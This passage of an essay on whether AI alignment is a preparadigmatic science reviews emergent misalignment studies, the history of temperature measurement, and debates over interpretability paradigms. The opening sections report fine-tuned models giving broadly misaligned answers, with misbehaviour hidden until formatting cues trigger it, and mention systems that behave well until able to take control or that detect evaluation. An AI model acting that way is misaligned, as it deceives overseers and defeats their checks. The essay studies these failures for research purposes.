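It much more easily meets the second condition, that a paradigm leaves its adherents plenty of problems to solve. One such problem is why the effect happens. According to Nature Asia's English summary, it remains unclear how bad behaviour spreads between tasks.

Wang and colleagues looked for an answer inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, to compare the features before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. The most powerful corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, fine-tuning brings out a bad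 character that the model had already learned to represent.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close 822 prompts were to the training examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the worse the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and "evilness" was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Models that the researchers had merely told to act evil showed no such pattern. Putting the same training content into a different format, such as rewriting medical advice as code, weakened the effect by about half on average.

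Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. This agreement suggests that the field is making cumulative progress on at least one part of the problem.

Even so, these problems are not yet puzzles in Kuhn's sense, because researchers lack settled rules for recognising a solution. Domingues and colleagues say the rival explanations make competing predictions, but each rests on a different combination of data, models and training, so nobody can test them against one another. That seems slightly too strong, since Li and colleagues tested two of the explanations in a shared setup. They took the supposed "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model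 became more misaligned. This counts against a single direction that works for every dataset, though it leaves open whether some models acquire personas.

Measurement is also unsettled, whereas Franklin's successors could use his theory to decide what to measure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in one model and at first found that only 40 examples of good financial advice reversed it. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared after they matched the lengths. Domingues and colleagues propose replacing the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items and excludes any on the subject of the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice is expected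 to give more of it. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

The proposed remedies work less well than they first appeared to. Wang and colleagues reported that training on about 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, later showed that such remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the rate rose to 25 per cent. A model trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000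 good examples also misbehaved when prompts contained such cues.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, so that it does not learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that particular prompts could trigger misalignment after this remedy too, though less so when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi expects the method to carry over to more capable models but not fully to sufficiently advanced ones, and adds that the underlying problem presumably won't carry over fully either.

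### What it would still lack

So far, emergent misalignment resembles the Leyden jar more than Franklin's explanation of it. Several groups are trying to explain this strange, repeatable effect, but none has an explanation that the others use as a model. Kuhn credits the jar to a school that was following its own theory, whereas Li and colleagues say that Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident.

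Somebody would have to solve the effect before it could become an exemplar for experimental work. They might predict from the training data which behaviours would go wrong and on which prompts, then correct them in a way that survived the tests Dubiński and colleagues used. Other researchers would also need to be able to reuse the solution by treating a new case of bad generalisation as a version of this one, much as Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's pendulums. The solution could be imperfect, as Kuhn's paradigms always were at first.

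An exemplar for alignment as a whole would have to do more. In these experiments researchers cause the misalignment themselves, and they can easily see that an answer recommending human enslavement is bad. Many alignment researchers worry more about systems whose mistakes people cannot recognise, or that behave well until they are powerful enough to take control. A complete explanation of emergent misalignment might not help with either kind of system, or help people in agent foundations work out what an agent or a goal is.

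Perhaps no single result could serve every part of the field. Kuhn notes that solid-state physicists and field theorists both use the Schrödinger equation, but share only its more elementary applications. Their exemplars diverge as they specialise, but both groups start with the same ones, including the inclined plane and the conical pendulum. Alignment seems to have no shared introductory problem that students of agent foundations and students of interpretability both learn to solve before they specialise.

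## No unifying theory

Even if no single solved problem can serve every part of alignment, a theory might connect the parts. Thermodynamics did this for heat. With a few concepts that earlier investigators lacked, it explains why ice melts, why steam engines waste so much of their fuel and why air warms when a pump compresses it. Thermometers date from the early seventeenth century, but a clear distinction between heat and temperature came only in the mid-eighteenth, mainly from the chemist Joseph Black (Fenby, *Heat*, 1987). Warming a bath takes more heat than boiling a cup of water, although the bath ends up at a lower temperature. Anyone who treats the two as the same will struggle to explain why melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer.

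Alignment is preparadigmatic in the sense that it has no unifying theoretical concepts. Researchers can list failures in AI systems, such as deception, sycophancy and emergent misalignment, and can partly explain some of them. But they cannot derive these failures from a common account of what goals are and how training produces them.

In *The Plan*, Wentworth says that much of his work aims at a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would reliably measure the high-level concepts in any system and present them in a standard form. Researchers could use it to test whether a neural network has a concept of trees or of human values, and get a number they could compare across networks. He thought this would be like introducing the thermometer to the study of thermodynamics.

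### Lesions in a microprocessor

Daniel Tan, who works on mechanistic interpretability, argued in a 2024 forum post about whether that subfield has good paradigms that researchers without the right concepts can fail to understand a system even when they can observe all of it. One of his examples is what neuroscientists would learn if they studied a computer chip the way they study brains. Tan calls this a thought experiment, but Jonas and Kording carried it out in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017).

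Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which other people had reconstructed from microscope images. They could see the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire while the chip started up one of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall). Neuroscientists often study a brain area by observing what an animal can no longer do after that area is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same to the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on. If the game then failed to draw its first frame, they counted that as a loss of function.

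Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. Each transistor does a small job in a circuit such as an adder, which any program can use. A transistor may matter to only one game because the others don't need that job while starting up, so these results don't show that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

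Jonas and Kording's other methods also found patterns that explained little. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. When the researchers compressed all the activity into six components, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them did not reveal how the chip computes. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students can explain this hierarchy, but none of the methods recovered it, even with complete data.

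The study supports Tan's point only in part. Jonas and Kording thought better theories would have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them. But they also wanted better methods of analysis and experiments that isolate a single computation, and knowing about adders is much less than having a unifying theory. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, calls the study controversial, and Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in many ways. Engineers designed the chip as a hierarchy, so there was a tidy explanation to find, but nobody designed the internal organisation of a brain or a trained neural network.

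Tan takes another example from Lucius Bushnaq, which shows more directly how a missing concept can mislead people. Suppose part of a neural network tracks the entropy of a physical system, which rises when the system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Researchers who had never heard of entropy would see this part respond to both changes and would probably conclude that it tracked two unrelated things.

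### Candidate theories in interpretability

Many people hope that mechanistic interpretability will lead to a "grand unifying theory" of deep learning. Tan thinks this requires paradigms that are well supported, apply to many cases and give researchers something to build on. Tan gives three candidate paradigms a score out of five for each of these qualities.

| Candidate | Support | Generality | Open-endedness |
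|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformers | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition hypothesis | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Anthropic's 2021 mathematical framework breaks down the computation in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, into many simpler, almost linear parts. Tan considers it a great paradigm but too low-level. It resembles a complete chemical description of an animal, which would be accurate but would not show whether the animal has goals.

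According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in their internal activity. Researchers have found such directions for truth, sentiment and the positions of pieces on a game board, but networks arrange some concepts in a circle instead. If researchers can't find a direction for a concept, the concept may not be linear, or the data may just be poor. Tan therefore complains that people mostly invoke the hypothesis after finding something linear.

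The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is possible because the features rarely occur together. This could explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but other hypotheses could also explain it.

Tan's criteria are closer to the criteria for a good theory than to Kuhn's conditions for a paradigm, since a theory could meet them all without any researchers adopting it. Tan concedes that practical researchers may not need full rigour as long as an incomplete theory helps them make AI systems safer.

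### Theory first

The theory sense supports putting foundational theory first. Wentworth's main argument for this is that theory lets people reason about systems they have not yet built. This matters in alignment because the systems people worry about most do not exist yet. Wentworth's example is modularity, the tendency of trained networks and living things to have fairly separate parts. Researchers could train many networks, compute a modularity score for each and fit a curve to the results. He expects the curve to work well until somebody builds a network very different from those in the sample. If researchers knew why training produces modules, they could check whether the same reasons applied to the new network.

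He also expects the benefits to come quickly once a theory starts to work. He says that applying a theory is very hard only the first few times, and that inventing other solid-state devices became much easier after the first field-effect transistor worked.

Gao has a more general version of this idea, that alignment may need a paradigm shift before it can make substantial progress on superhuman systems. If so, researchers who choose a metric and steadily improve on it might never get there. But Gao treated the right strategy as an open question, and proposed searching the history of AI and other sciences for how incremental work relates to paradigm shifts. The possibilities on Gao's list include:

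- Incremental work has almost no effect on when shifts happen, and people can tell in advance which projects might cause one.
- It brings attention and money into a field, but paying for potential shifts directly would produce them just as soon.
- It keeps cautious funders happy, because they want to see regular results.
- It causes most shifts by accident, when someone trying to make a small improvement uncovers something deeper.
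- It lays foundations without which most shifts cannot happen, however hard people look for them.

If incremental work does nothing to bring about a paradigm shift, or only raises money, funders should pay for long shots such as foundational theory. If it leads to a shift by accident or lays the groundwork for one, cutting it would delay a unifying theory. So a field can need a paradigm shift without needing to put theory first.

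### How people learned to measure temperature

The study of temperature is one of the histories Gao's project could have used, and some alignment researchers already know it well. Adam Shimi's *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation* recommends *Inventing Temperature* (2004) by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science. Shimi likes the book because it describes what people do before they have an established discipline to rely on. A member of the LessWrong team said the book seemed to be part of an "unofficial canon" for people who study preparadigmatic science.

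Early thermometers were not standardised. A presentation by BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, includes a thermometer from 1754 with 18 different scales. To make thermometers agree, people needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. But without a reliable thermometer, it was hard to know whether a point was fixed. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts how much trouble the boiling point of water caused. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments disagreed about it by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of some water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. People eventually found that the steam above boiling water was a better standard than the water.

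Fixed points did not settle how to measure the temperatures between them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Chang's book, gives readings for thermometers that agree at 0 and 100°C. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To decide which is right, people need to know how each liquid expands with temperature. In Chang's general statement of the problem, they want to know a quantity *X* but can observe only *Y*, so they need a law *X* = *f*(*Y*), which they cannot test without already knowing *X*.

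De Luc tried to get round this by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on one filled with alcohol and 19.2 on one filled with water. He concluded that mercury was best. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. Others, who thought of heat as a substance called caloric, disputed this on theoretical grounds. John Dalton's version of the theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied they were colder.

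Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric theory to argue for gas thermometers instead. Let *ρ* be the density of a gas and *c* the free caloric in each molecule. Laplace argued that the pressure *P* comes from caloric repelling caloric, and that the temperature *T* is the density of free caloric in the surrounding space, which gave him

P = K₁ρ²c²

T = K₂ρc²

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Density is inversely proportional to volume *V*, so P = KT/V, where K is another constant. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas is then proportional to its temperature. Physicists still accept this relation for an ideal gas, but they gave up caloric long ago. Laplace had the right instrument for the wrong reasons, and in 1821 nobody had a good independent way to check either.

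In work published in 1847, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made more progress with a less demanding test, which required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures. In Chang's words, he made temperature more observable "without relying on theories".

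His test still assumed that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation, and the apparatus in his air thermometer included mercury thermometers, though only where their errors would have little effect. The test also needed some luck, because it would not have given a clear answer if several types of thermometer had each been consistent but disagreed with the others, or if none had been consistent.

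### When theory caught up

Thermodynamics came later and drew on this work. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on the properties of any particular substance. He based his first, in 1848, on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, and used Regnault's observations to calculate its values. By 1854 he had changed the definition to take account of James Joule's finding that heat and work can turn into each other. For an ideal, perfectly reversible engine that takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives off heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, he set

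T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Nobody can build such an engine, so Thomson and Joule measured how much real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening, and used the results to correct air thermometers. In their table, reproduced in NYU's notes, the largest correction between 0 and 300°C was about 0.4 degrees, so the instrument Regnault had chosen by his test was already nearly right.

Later physicists refined the scale by repeated correction. They wrote the law for a real gas as

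pv = (1 − φ)RT

where *p* is pressure, *v* is volume and R is a constant. The term φ measures how far the gas departs from the ideal. It depends on *T*, the quantity they were trying to find, so they used the air thermometer's reading for *T*, calculated φ, corrected the thermometer and could then repeat the process. This looks circular but works because φ is tiny. At 300°C and normal pressure it is about 0.0001, and an error of half a degree changes it by only about a quarter of 1 per cent. Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration: people start from standards they cannot fully justify and use them to produce better ones.

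So reliable measurement came before the theory that physicists now accept, though some theory always came first. Chang's history is an example of Gao's last possibility, that incremental work lays the foundations. Theory was still necessary to explain why gas thermometers did well and to correct their remaining errors. But if people had waited for the right theory of heat before trying to improve thermometers, they would have had much less to build that theory on. Wentworth's comparison implies the same, since thermometers existed more than two centuries before thermodynamics. Wentworth hopes to get his thermometer from a theory of abstraction, which reverses the historical order.

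### Measuring AI systems the same way

If alignment researchers followed Regnault, they would build several imperfect measures and see which ones gave consistent results. A researcher at METR defends a version of this approach in *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*. The researcher argues that when different measures agree, they are probably detecting a common cause, and that this cause is a better candidate for a scientific concept than whatever people first had in mind. The evidence is stronger if the measures work in different ways and agree over a wide range of situations. Agreement isn't proof, because two distinct properties can rise and fall together in every case examined so far.

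This problem already occurs in alignment. Scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities, so when two such benchmarks give similar results, they may both be measuring capability. Even capability is harder to define than temperature, according to the METR researcher. If one model is better at programming and another at translating Latin, which is more capable depends on what people want done. It is also unclear whether to measure the model alone or together with the software around it.

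Measuring much more powerful systems is harder still, because existing measures may stop working. Potters had a similar problem with kilns, which were too hot for ordinary thermometers. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. Chang judges that the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their "main strength was in their agreement with each other". Unlike a kiln, an AI system might also detect that someone is measuring it.

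### Kwa's objections and the Apollo programme

Kwa argued in a comment on Shimi's recommendation that alignment researchers had overrated the idea of preparadigmatic science and would learn more from complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. Kwa gave five reasons when another reader asked why.

Kwa's first complaint is that not everyone accepts Kuhn's ideas, which have little clear support beyond the cases in his book. A study that defined terms such as "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely and tested them on data since the 1960s could change Kwa's mind. The complaint is a fair reason not to infer a research strategy from Kuhn's stages alone, particularly since Kuhn thought them too schematic. It does not affect the claim that alignment lacks a unifying theory, which people can check without relying on his ideas.

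Kwa also says that terms like "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstandings. Gao's reference to a paradigm shift in a preparadigmatic field is an example. Writers could avoid this by saying what they think the field is missing.

A more substantial objection is that alignment has a practical goal, which is to build a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists trying to understand nature can disagree about what counts as progress or as an explanation, whereas Kwa thinks alignment researchers mostly agree about ends and are confused about means. But Kwa describes the goal so broadly that people can accept it and still disagree about what to build. Some want reliable tools, and others mainly want to prevent a takeover. Part of the confusion about means is also disagreement over what would count as evidence of success, which is much like the disputes Kuhn described.

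Kwa's next reason is that theories about agents will probably look more like biology than physics. Physicists can often find a concept like temperature that makes the laws simple, but Kwa expects agents to be complex and hard to predict. Researchers would then understand roughly what is going on, and be able to communicate, long before they knew the exact mechanisms, and they would do most of their work during that period. If so, they may never find a theory like thermodynamics, and it would be a mistake to wait for one. Another reader similarly thought temperature unusually easy to measure, because objects in contact reach the same temperature, whereas neural networks contain many different kinds of thing.

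Shimi replied that this reader had too tidy a picture of how people develop even simple instruments. Temperature looks simple partly because the hard work has been done, and the modern international scale still uses polynomials of up to the fifteenth degree to fill the gaps between its fixed points. Kwa's argument still holds, though, because the laws physicists can state in terms of temperature are simple, and nobody has shown that anything similar is true of goals or values.

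Finally, Kwa argued in 2024 that researchers had lacked artificial agents to study, and so lacked the tools to develop testable theories of agency and alignment. Kwa made an exception for interpretability. This reason applies less now, since by 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner were using AI agents to do alignment research. Kwa had expected the preparadigmatic frame to become more useful as people learned to measure agency and misalignment, so by Kwa's reasoning it should be more useful now.

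Kwa doesn't mention Apollo in any of the five reasons, but the objection about building a product suggests why Kwa chose the comparison. NASA had a definite goal and had to make a huge number of parts work together. It could also rely on Newton's mechanics, by then more than 250 years old. The comparison is good if alignment researchers already understand enough and mainly need to engineer, test and integrate. Wentworth also compares alignment to reaching the moon, but thinks researchers are still at the stage of building gliders. Nobody in the thread answered Kwa's reasons directly. One participant pointed to Kwa's earlier post about the word. The LessWrong team member who featured Shimi's recommendation called the messy beginnings of a new science "one of the most important topics we have to figure out".

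### Theory in Kuhn's disciplinary matrix

For Kuhn, a field can have a paradigm without a unifying theory, because theory is only one part of his disciplinary matrix. Kindi writes that Kuhn's use of "paradigm" drew attention away from theories as sets of statements and towards what scientists do. Kuhn says in his fifth chapter that scientists can agree on what their paradigm is without agreeing on how to interpret it fully or why it works. Chemists who used Dalton's laws while arguing about atoms were in this position. Alignment researchers could be too, if they shared a few solved problems and ways of measuring but disagreed about what a goal is.

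Kuhn gave theory a larger role in his later reply to his critics, arguing that a mature field needs a theory behind its predictive methods. Regnault's thermometry in 1847 would probably have failed this test, because he could not explain why air thermometers were more consistent than mercury ones. He could still tell a better thermometer from a worse one, and Thomson later used his measurements to build the theory Regnault lacked.

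## No paradigm worth having: the dispute over interpretability

Researchers who have working methods can still call their field preparadigmatic, in an evaluative sense, because they doubt that those methods will achieve what they need. Two people can agree on everything that a field's members share and still disagree about whether the field is preparadigmatic, because they disagree about how good the shared things are. The fullest debate about this sense followed Sharkey's essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), which grew out of a talk at Google DeepMind. Sharkey warns that the essay is vague in places and that its conclusion is partly subjective.

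### An inherited paradigm

Sharkey claims that mechanistic interpretability has never been preparadigmatic, because it took almost all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Connectionists model thinking with networks of simple connected units. Interpretability researchers got from these fields the ideas that networks represent things, that one representation can be spread over many neurons, that several representations can overlap in the same neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones.

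Interpretability and neuroscience also use similar methods. To find out what an artificial neuron does, interpretability researchers look for the inputs that activate it most, much as Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959 with neurons in the visual system of cats. Interpretability researchers also interfere with parts of a network and watch what changes, as neuroscientists do when they burn, cool or stimulate brain tissue. In both fields, showing that a neuron takes part in an interesting representation can count as a contribution. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

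Sharkey regrets that interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience. Brains are very hard to experiment on, and the field has not made a huge amount of progress. But he argues that researchers can be unhappy with a paradigm and still have one.

Kuhn made a similar exception for fields like biochemistry, which never had a pre-paradigm period because they grew out of mature specialties. Sharkey's own complaint suggests that computational neuroscience was not a mature specialty. His best evidence is probably Hubel and Wiesel's experiment. He lists it as a method, but it is close to an exemplar, since researchers have modelled new studies on it for decades.

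A reader with a background in neuroscience, commenting on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, doubted that the field had inherited its ideas specifically from neuroscience. Many of them date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped heavily, and switching something off to see what happens is a basic experiment in nearly every science. The reader agreed that computational neuroscience is the best candidate if one must name a field other than machine learning, but thought this "a low bar". Another reader asked why Sharkey's history left out most earlier work on explaining machine-learning models, where researchers had already run into many of the same difficulties.

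Sharkey concedes that whether interpretability is preparadigmatic depends on which larger field it is placed in. It could "very validly" count as preparadigmatic within machine learning, because its researchers had to fight for recognition there and establish their own facts, concepts and practices. He thinks this view is compatible with seeing interpretability as part of neuroscience, which he prefers because of how he came to the subject.

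Kuhn's later advice makes the choice somewhat less personal. He suggested identifying a community first and then asking what its members share. Sharkey remarks in the comments that surprisingly few neuroscientists have started studying large artificial networks. This suggests that interpretability researchers are a separate community, which may have borrowed a paradigm from neuroscience but has to be judged by what its own members now accept.

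### Two waves and their anomalies

Sharkey divides the subfield's history into "waves", or small paradigms within the inherited one. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many machine-learning researchers doubted that neural networks contained any interesting structure, so finding and documenting some was enough. By the end of this period, researchers were describing networks as features connected into circuits.

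Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, were the anomaly that ended the first wave. The most famous one, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers cannot explain a network by listing what each neuron detects.

The second wave began in 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* studied in detail how a network could store more features than it has neurons. Suppose it has two neurons and three features. It can assign the features these directions, where the numbers are the activity of the first and second neuron:

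a = (1, 0)

b = (−1/2, √3/2)

c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A later part of the network can read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only *a* is present, the reading for *a* is 1 and the readings for *b* and *c* are −1/2, which the network can discard by setting negative readings to zero. If *a* and *b* are present together, their readings both drop to 1/2, so the scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. The first neuron takes part in all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic.

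Researchers use sparse dictionary learning to try to undo this compression. They train a second model to rebuild the network's activity by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, hoping that each entry is a single feature. In 2023 Anthropic researchers used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

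By 2025 Sharkey saw a new set of anomalies:

- Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seemed to need several dimensions, and researchers had no general way to find where such a feature began and ended.
- Features had geometric arrangements, such as circles, that the theory did not explain.
- Small dictionaries missed features, while the entries in large ones turned out not to be basic units.
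- A feature in a small dictionary could split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, or a general feature could stop responding to cases that a narrower one had absorbed.
- It was unclear what it meant for a representation to extend over several layers or attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words.
- Attempts to use the features for practical tasks had mixed results.

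He thought a crisis had begun, especially after a Google DeepMind team published disappointing results from practical tests of sparse dictionaries. He added that a crisis does not require everyone to be unhappy, and that second-wave researchers were still doing good work.

The end of the first wave poses a problem for Sharkey's main claim. Neuroscientists had known about neurons with several functions since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity". If interpretability researchers had inherited the whole paradigm, polysemantic neurons should not have surprised them. Sharkey calls this a "curious deviation". They may have borrowed neuroscience's tools without learning what neuroscientists had come to expect from those tools.

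### What the word adds

Below the essay, the commenter TsviBT asked what Sharkey would call a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, if not "pre-paradigmatic". Tan, who had written the 2024 post on interpretability's paradigms, suggested "lacks good paradigms". TsviBT replied that people need an actual word for the concept, which could be spelled out as "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". TsviBT argued that such fields have a lot in common, including how people should approach research and build up the field, and that a single word makes this easier to discuss.

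Tan agreed that words can help people coordinate, but could not see what category "preparadigmatic" named that the plain phrase did not. One answer suggested in the thread on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* is that good paradigms seem possible for the field, that people probably want them, and that their absence should shape current work.

"Lacks good paradigms" is clearer than "preparadigmatic", because the prefix "pre-" suggests that a good paradigm is on its way. Astrology lacks one too, and few scientists expect it to get one. A writer who thinks a good paradigm is possible can say so in another sentence and give reasons. "Preparadigmatic" also doesn't specify how the lack of a paradigm should shape the work, and readers who know Kuhn may take it to mean that researchers have no common achievement, which TsviBT did not claim. The plainer phrase invites people to ask which paradigm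 the speaker means and what is wrong with it.

TsviBT's qualification "relevant" is worth keeping, because a paradigm can be good at solving problems that do not matter for the speaker's purpose.

Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, asked whether any of this should change what an ordinary researcher does. He guessed that people who call the subfield preparadigmatic usually mean that it has no useful or good paradigm, and he wondered whether the dispute was only about words. Sharkey was "not actually sure if this is very action-relevant". He said that knowing more neuroscience might once have saved interpretability researchers some time, though not a huge amount, and that they had since largely overtaken neuroscience as a source of ideas.

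The two also disagreed about how far from current ideas to look for a better framework. Shai argued that the difficulty of working on brains cannot fully explain the slow progress, because researchers can run almost any experiment on an artificial network and still do not understand it well. He took this as weak evidence that the framework is wrong. Sharkey agreed that it might be, but did not think slow progress justified searching far from current ideas. He thought the next paradigm could just as easily be close to them, perhaps more easily, because people have to adopt it.

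### Searching under the streetlight

Wentworth makes a similar complaint about alignment as a whole. In a December 2024 postmortem of the field, he gave up the hope behind his five-year forecast. He granted that some paradigm formation had taken place, but thought the approach that had won out was searching under the streetlight. He meant that most alignment researchers work on problems they can make progress on, and that these are not the problems likely to decide whether humanity survives.

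He explains this mainly by selection. Alice, a hypothetical new researcher, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob, another new researcher, works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He produces some small but tangible results, which encourage him and keep his funders paying. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are important.

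The argument explains how a field could go wrong without anybody behaving badly. It is not evidence that this field has gone wrong, because the same process would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones. Wentworth accepts this. In the postmortem he mostly assumes that researchers are working on easy problems rather than the right ones, and he refers readers elsewhere for the case against particular research agendas.

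Wentworth's story also requires a good deal of agreement, because funders can reward Bob only if they recognise his results as progress on something. Bob chooses a solvable problem, as Kuhn's normal scientists do, but this worries Wentworth because researchers may have to control a very powerful AI system before they have the tools to do it.

As a remedy, Wentworth suggested recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of physics postdocs and giving them a community largely separate from the existing field. In a later comment, he said he cared less about raw intelligence than about how much applied mathematics physicists know. He thinks people usually start making progress on the hard parts of alignment by noticing that a problem resembles one from another subject and borrowing the tools that worked there. When asked whether a doctorate was necessary, he said that anyone who stayed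 motivated could learn most of this mathematics through self-study, and that people could practise on new problems outside AI.

A commenter called aysja disagreed about what was scarce. Aysja's list of skills for preparadigmatic work included:

- judging for oneself which ideas make sense
- inventing new concepts and hypotheses
- moving easily between details and large-scale structure
- believing that one can do better than everyone else has so far
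- noticing when one is confused, and being willing to stay confused for a long time

Aysja pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up many times. People who persist that long are often obsessed with their problem, because they have to resist financial and social pressure to do something else. Aysja therefore advised against filling a room with physics postdocs and hoping for progress. Aysja thought the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality that led many readers to take up alignment, had been a better way to find suitable people.

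Another reader found this appealing but noted that aysja had given only successful examples. Plenty of obsessed people may have spent their lives on the wrong idea and been forgotten. The reader had not seen promising work from people who had these qualities but were not also visibly very clever. Even if the list is right, funders would struggle to use it, because someone who stays productively confused for years has no more to show them than Alice did and may look just like someone who is getting nowhere. The reader preferred candidates who could fund themselves or find a way to explain their progress.

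Others questioned whether Einstein worked alone. He sent more than 14,500 letters and received more than 16,200, though it is unclear how many were about physics. His friend Marcel Grossmann also helped him find the geometry he needed for general relativity.

Einstein is also a strange model for preparadigmatic research. He had learned the same mechanics and electromagnetism as other physicists, and could say where the two conflicted. Kuhn treats relativity as a revolution, in which one paradigm replaced another. Kuhn gives Wentworth some support by observing that people who invent a new paradigm are nearly always very young or new to the field. But those people were replacing a paradigm that others had built and tested, which is a different task from creating a field's first.

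### Work for a crisis and work for a divided field

Shai's question therefore has a more practical answer than Sharkey gave. In a crisis, researchers have enough in common to list where their methods fail. A newcomer can pick one of these anomalies and be fairly sure that colleagues will care about a solution. Anyone proposing a replacement knows that it must resolve the anomalies without losing too much of what the old methods could explain. Learning the old methods is worthwhile even for someone who dislikes them, because it is otherwise hard to recognise where they fail.

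In a pre-paradigm period no such list exists. Each school has its own difficulties, which its rivals may blame on a silly starting point. A researcher cannot win over those rivals by repairing a theory they never accepted. It may be more useful to develop one school's ideas on the cases they handle best until they produce something others cannot ignore, as the electricians did with the Leyden jar.

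Sharkey's essay is an example of the first kind of work. He lists anomalies and then judges a candidate for the third wave by whether it could resolve them. Somebody who thought interpretability had no paradigm might ignore the list and start again from the foundations. The opposite mistake is to treat all of alignment as in crisis. Theorists who never relied on experiments with language models have not lost confidence in those experiments, and a better way of finding features would not resolve any anomaly in agent foundations.

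### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey's candidate is parameter decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues) introduced in January 2025. Sparse dictionaries break up a network's activity as it handles an input, while parameter decomposition breaks up the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute that activity.

It starts from the assumption that a network does not use all its stored knowledge on every input. If some part of the parameters stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove that part without affecting answers to unrelated questions. They look for components that add up to the original parameters. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

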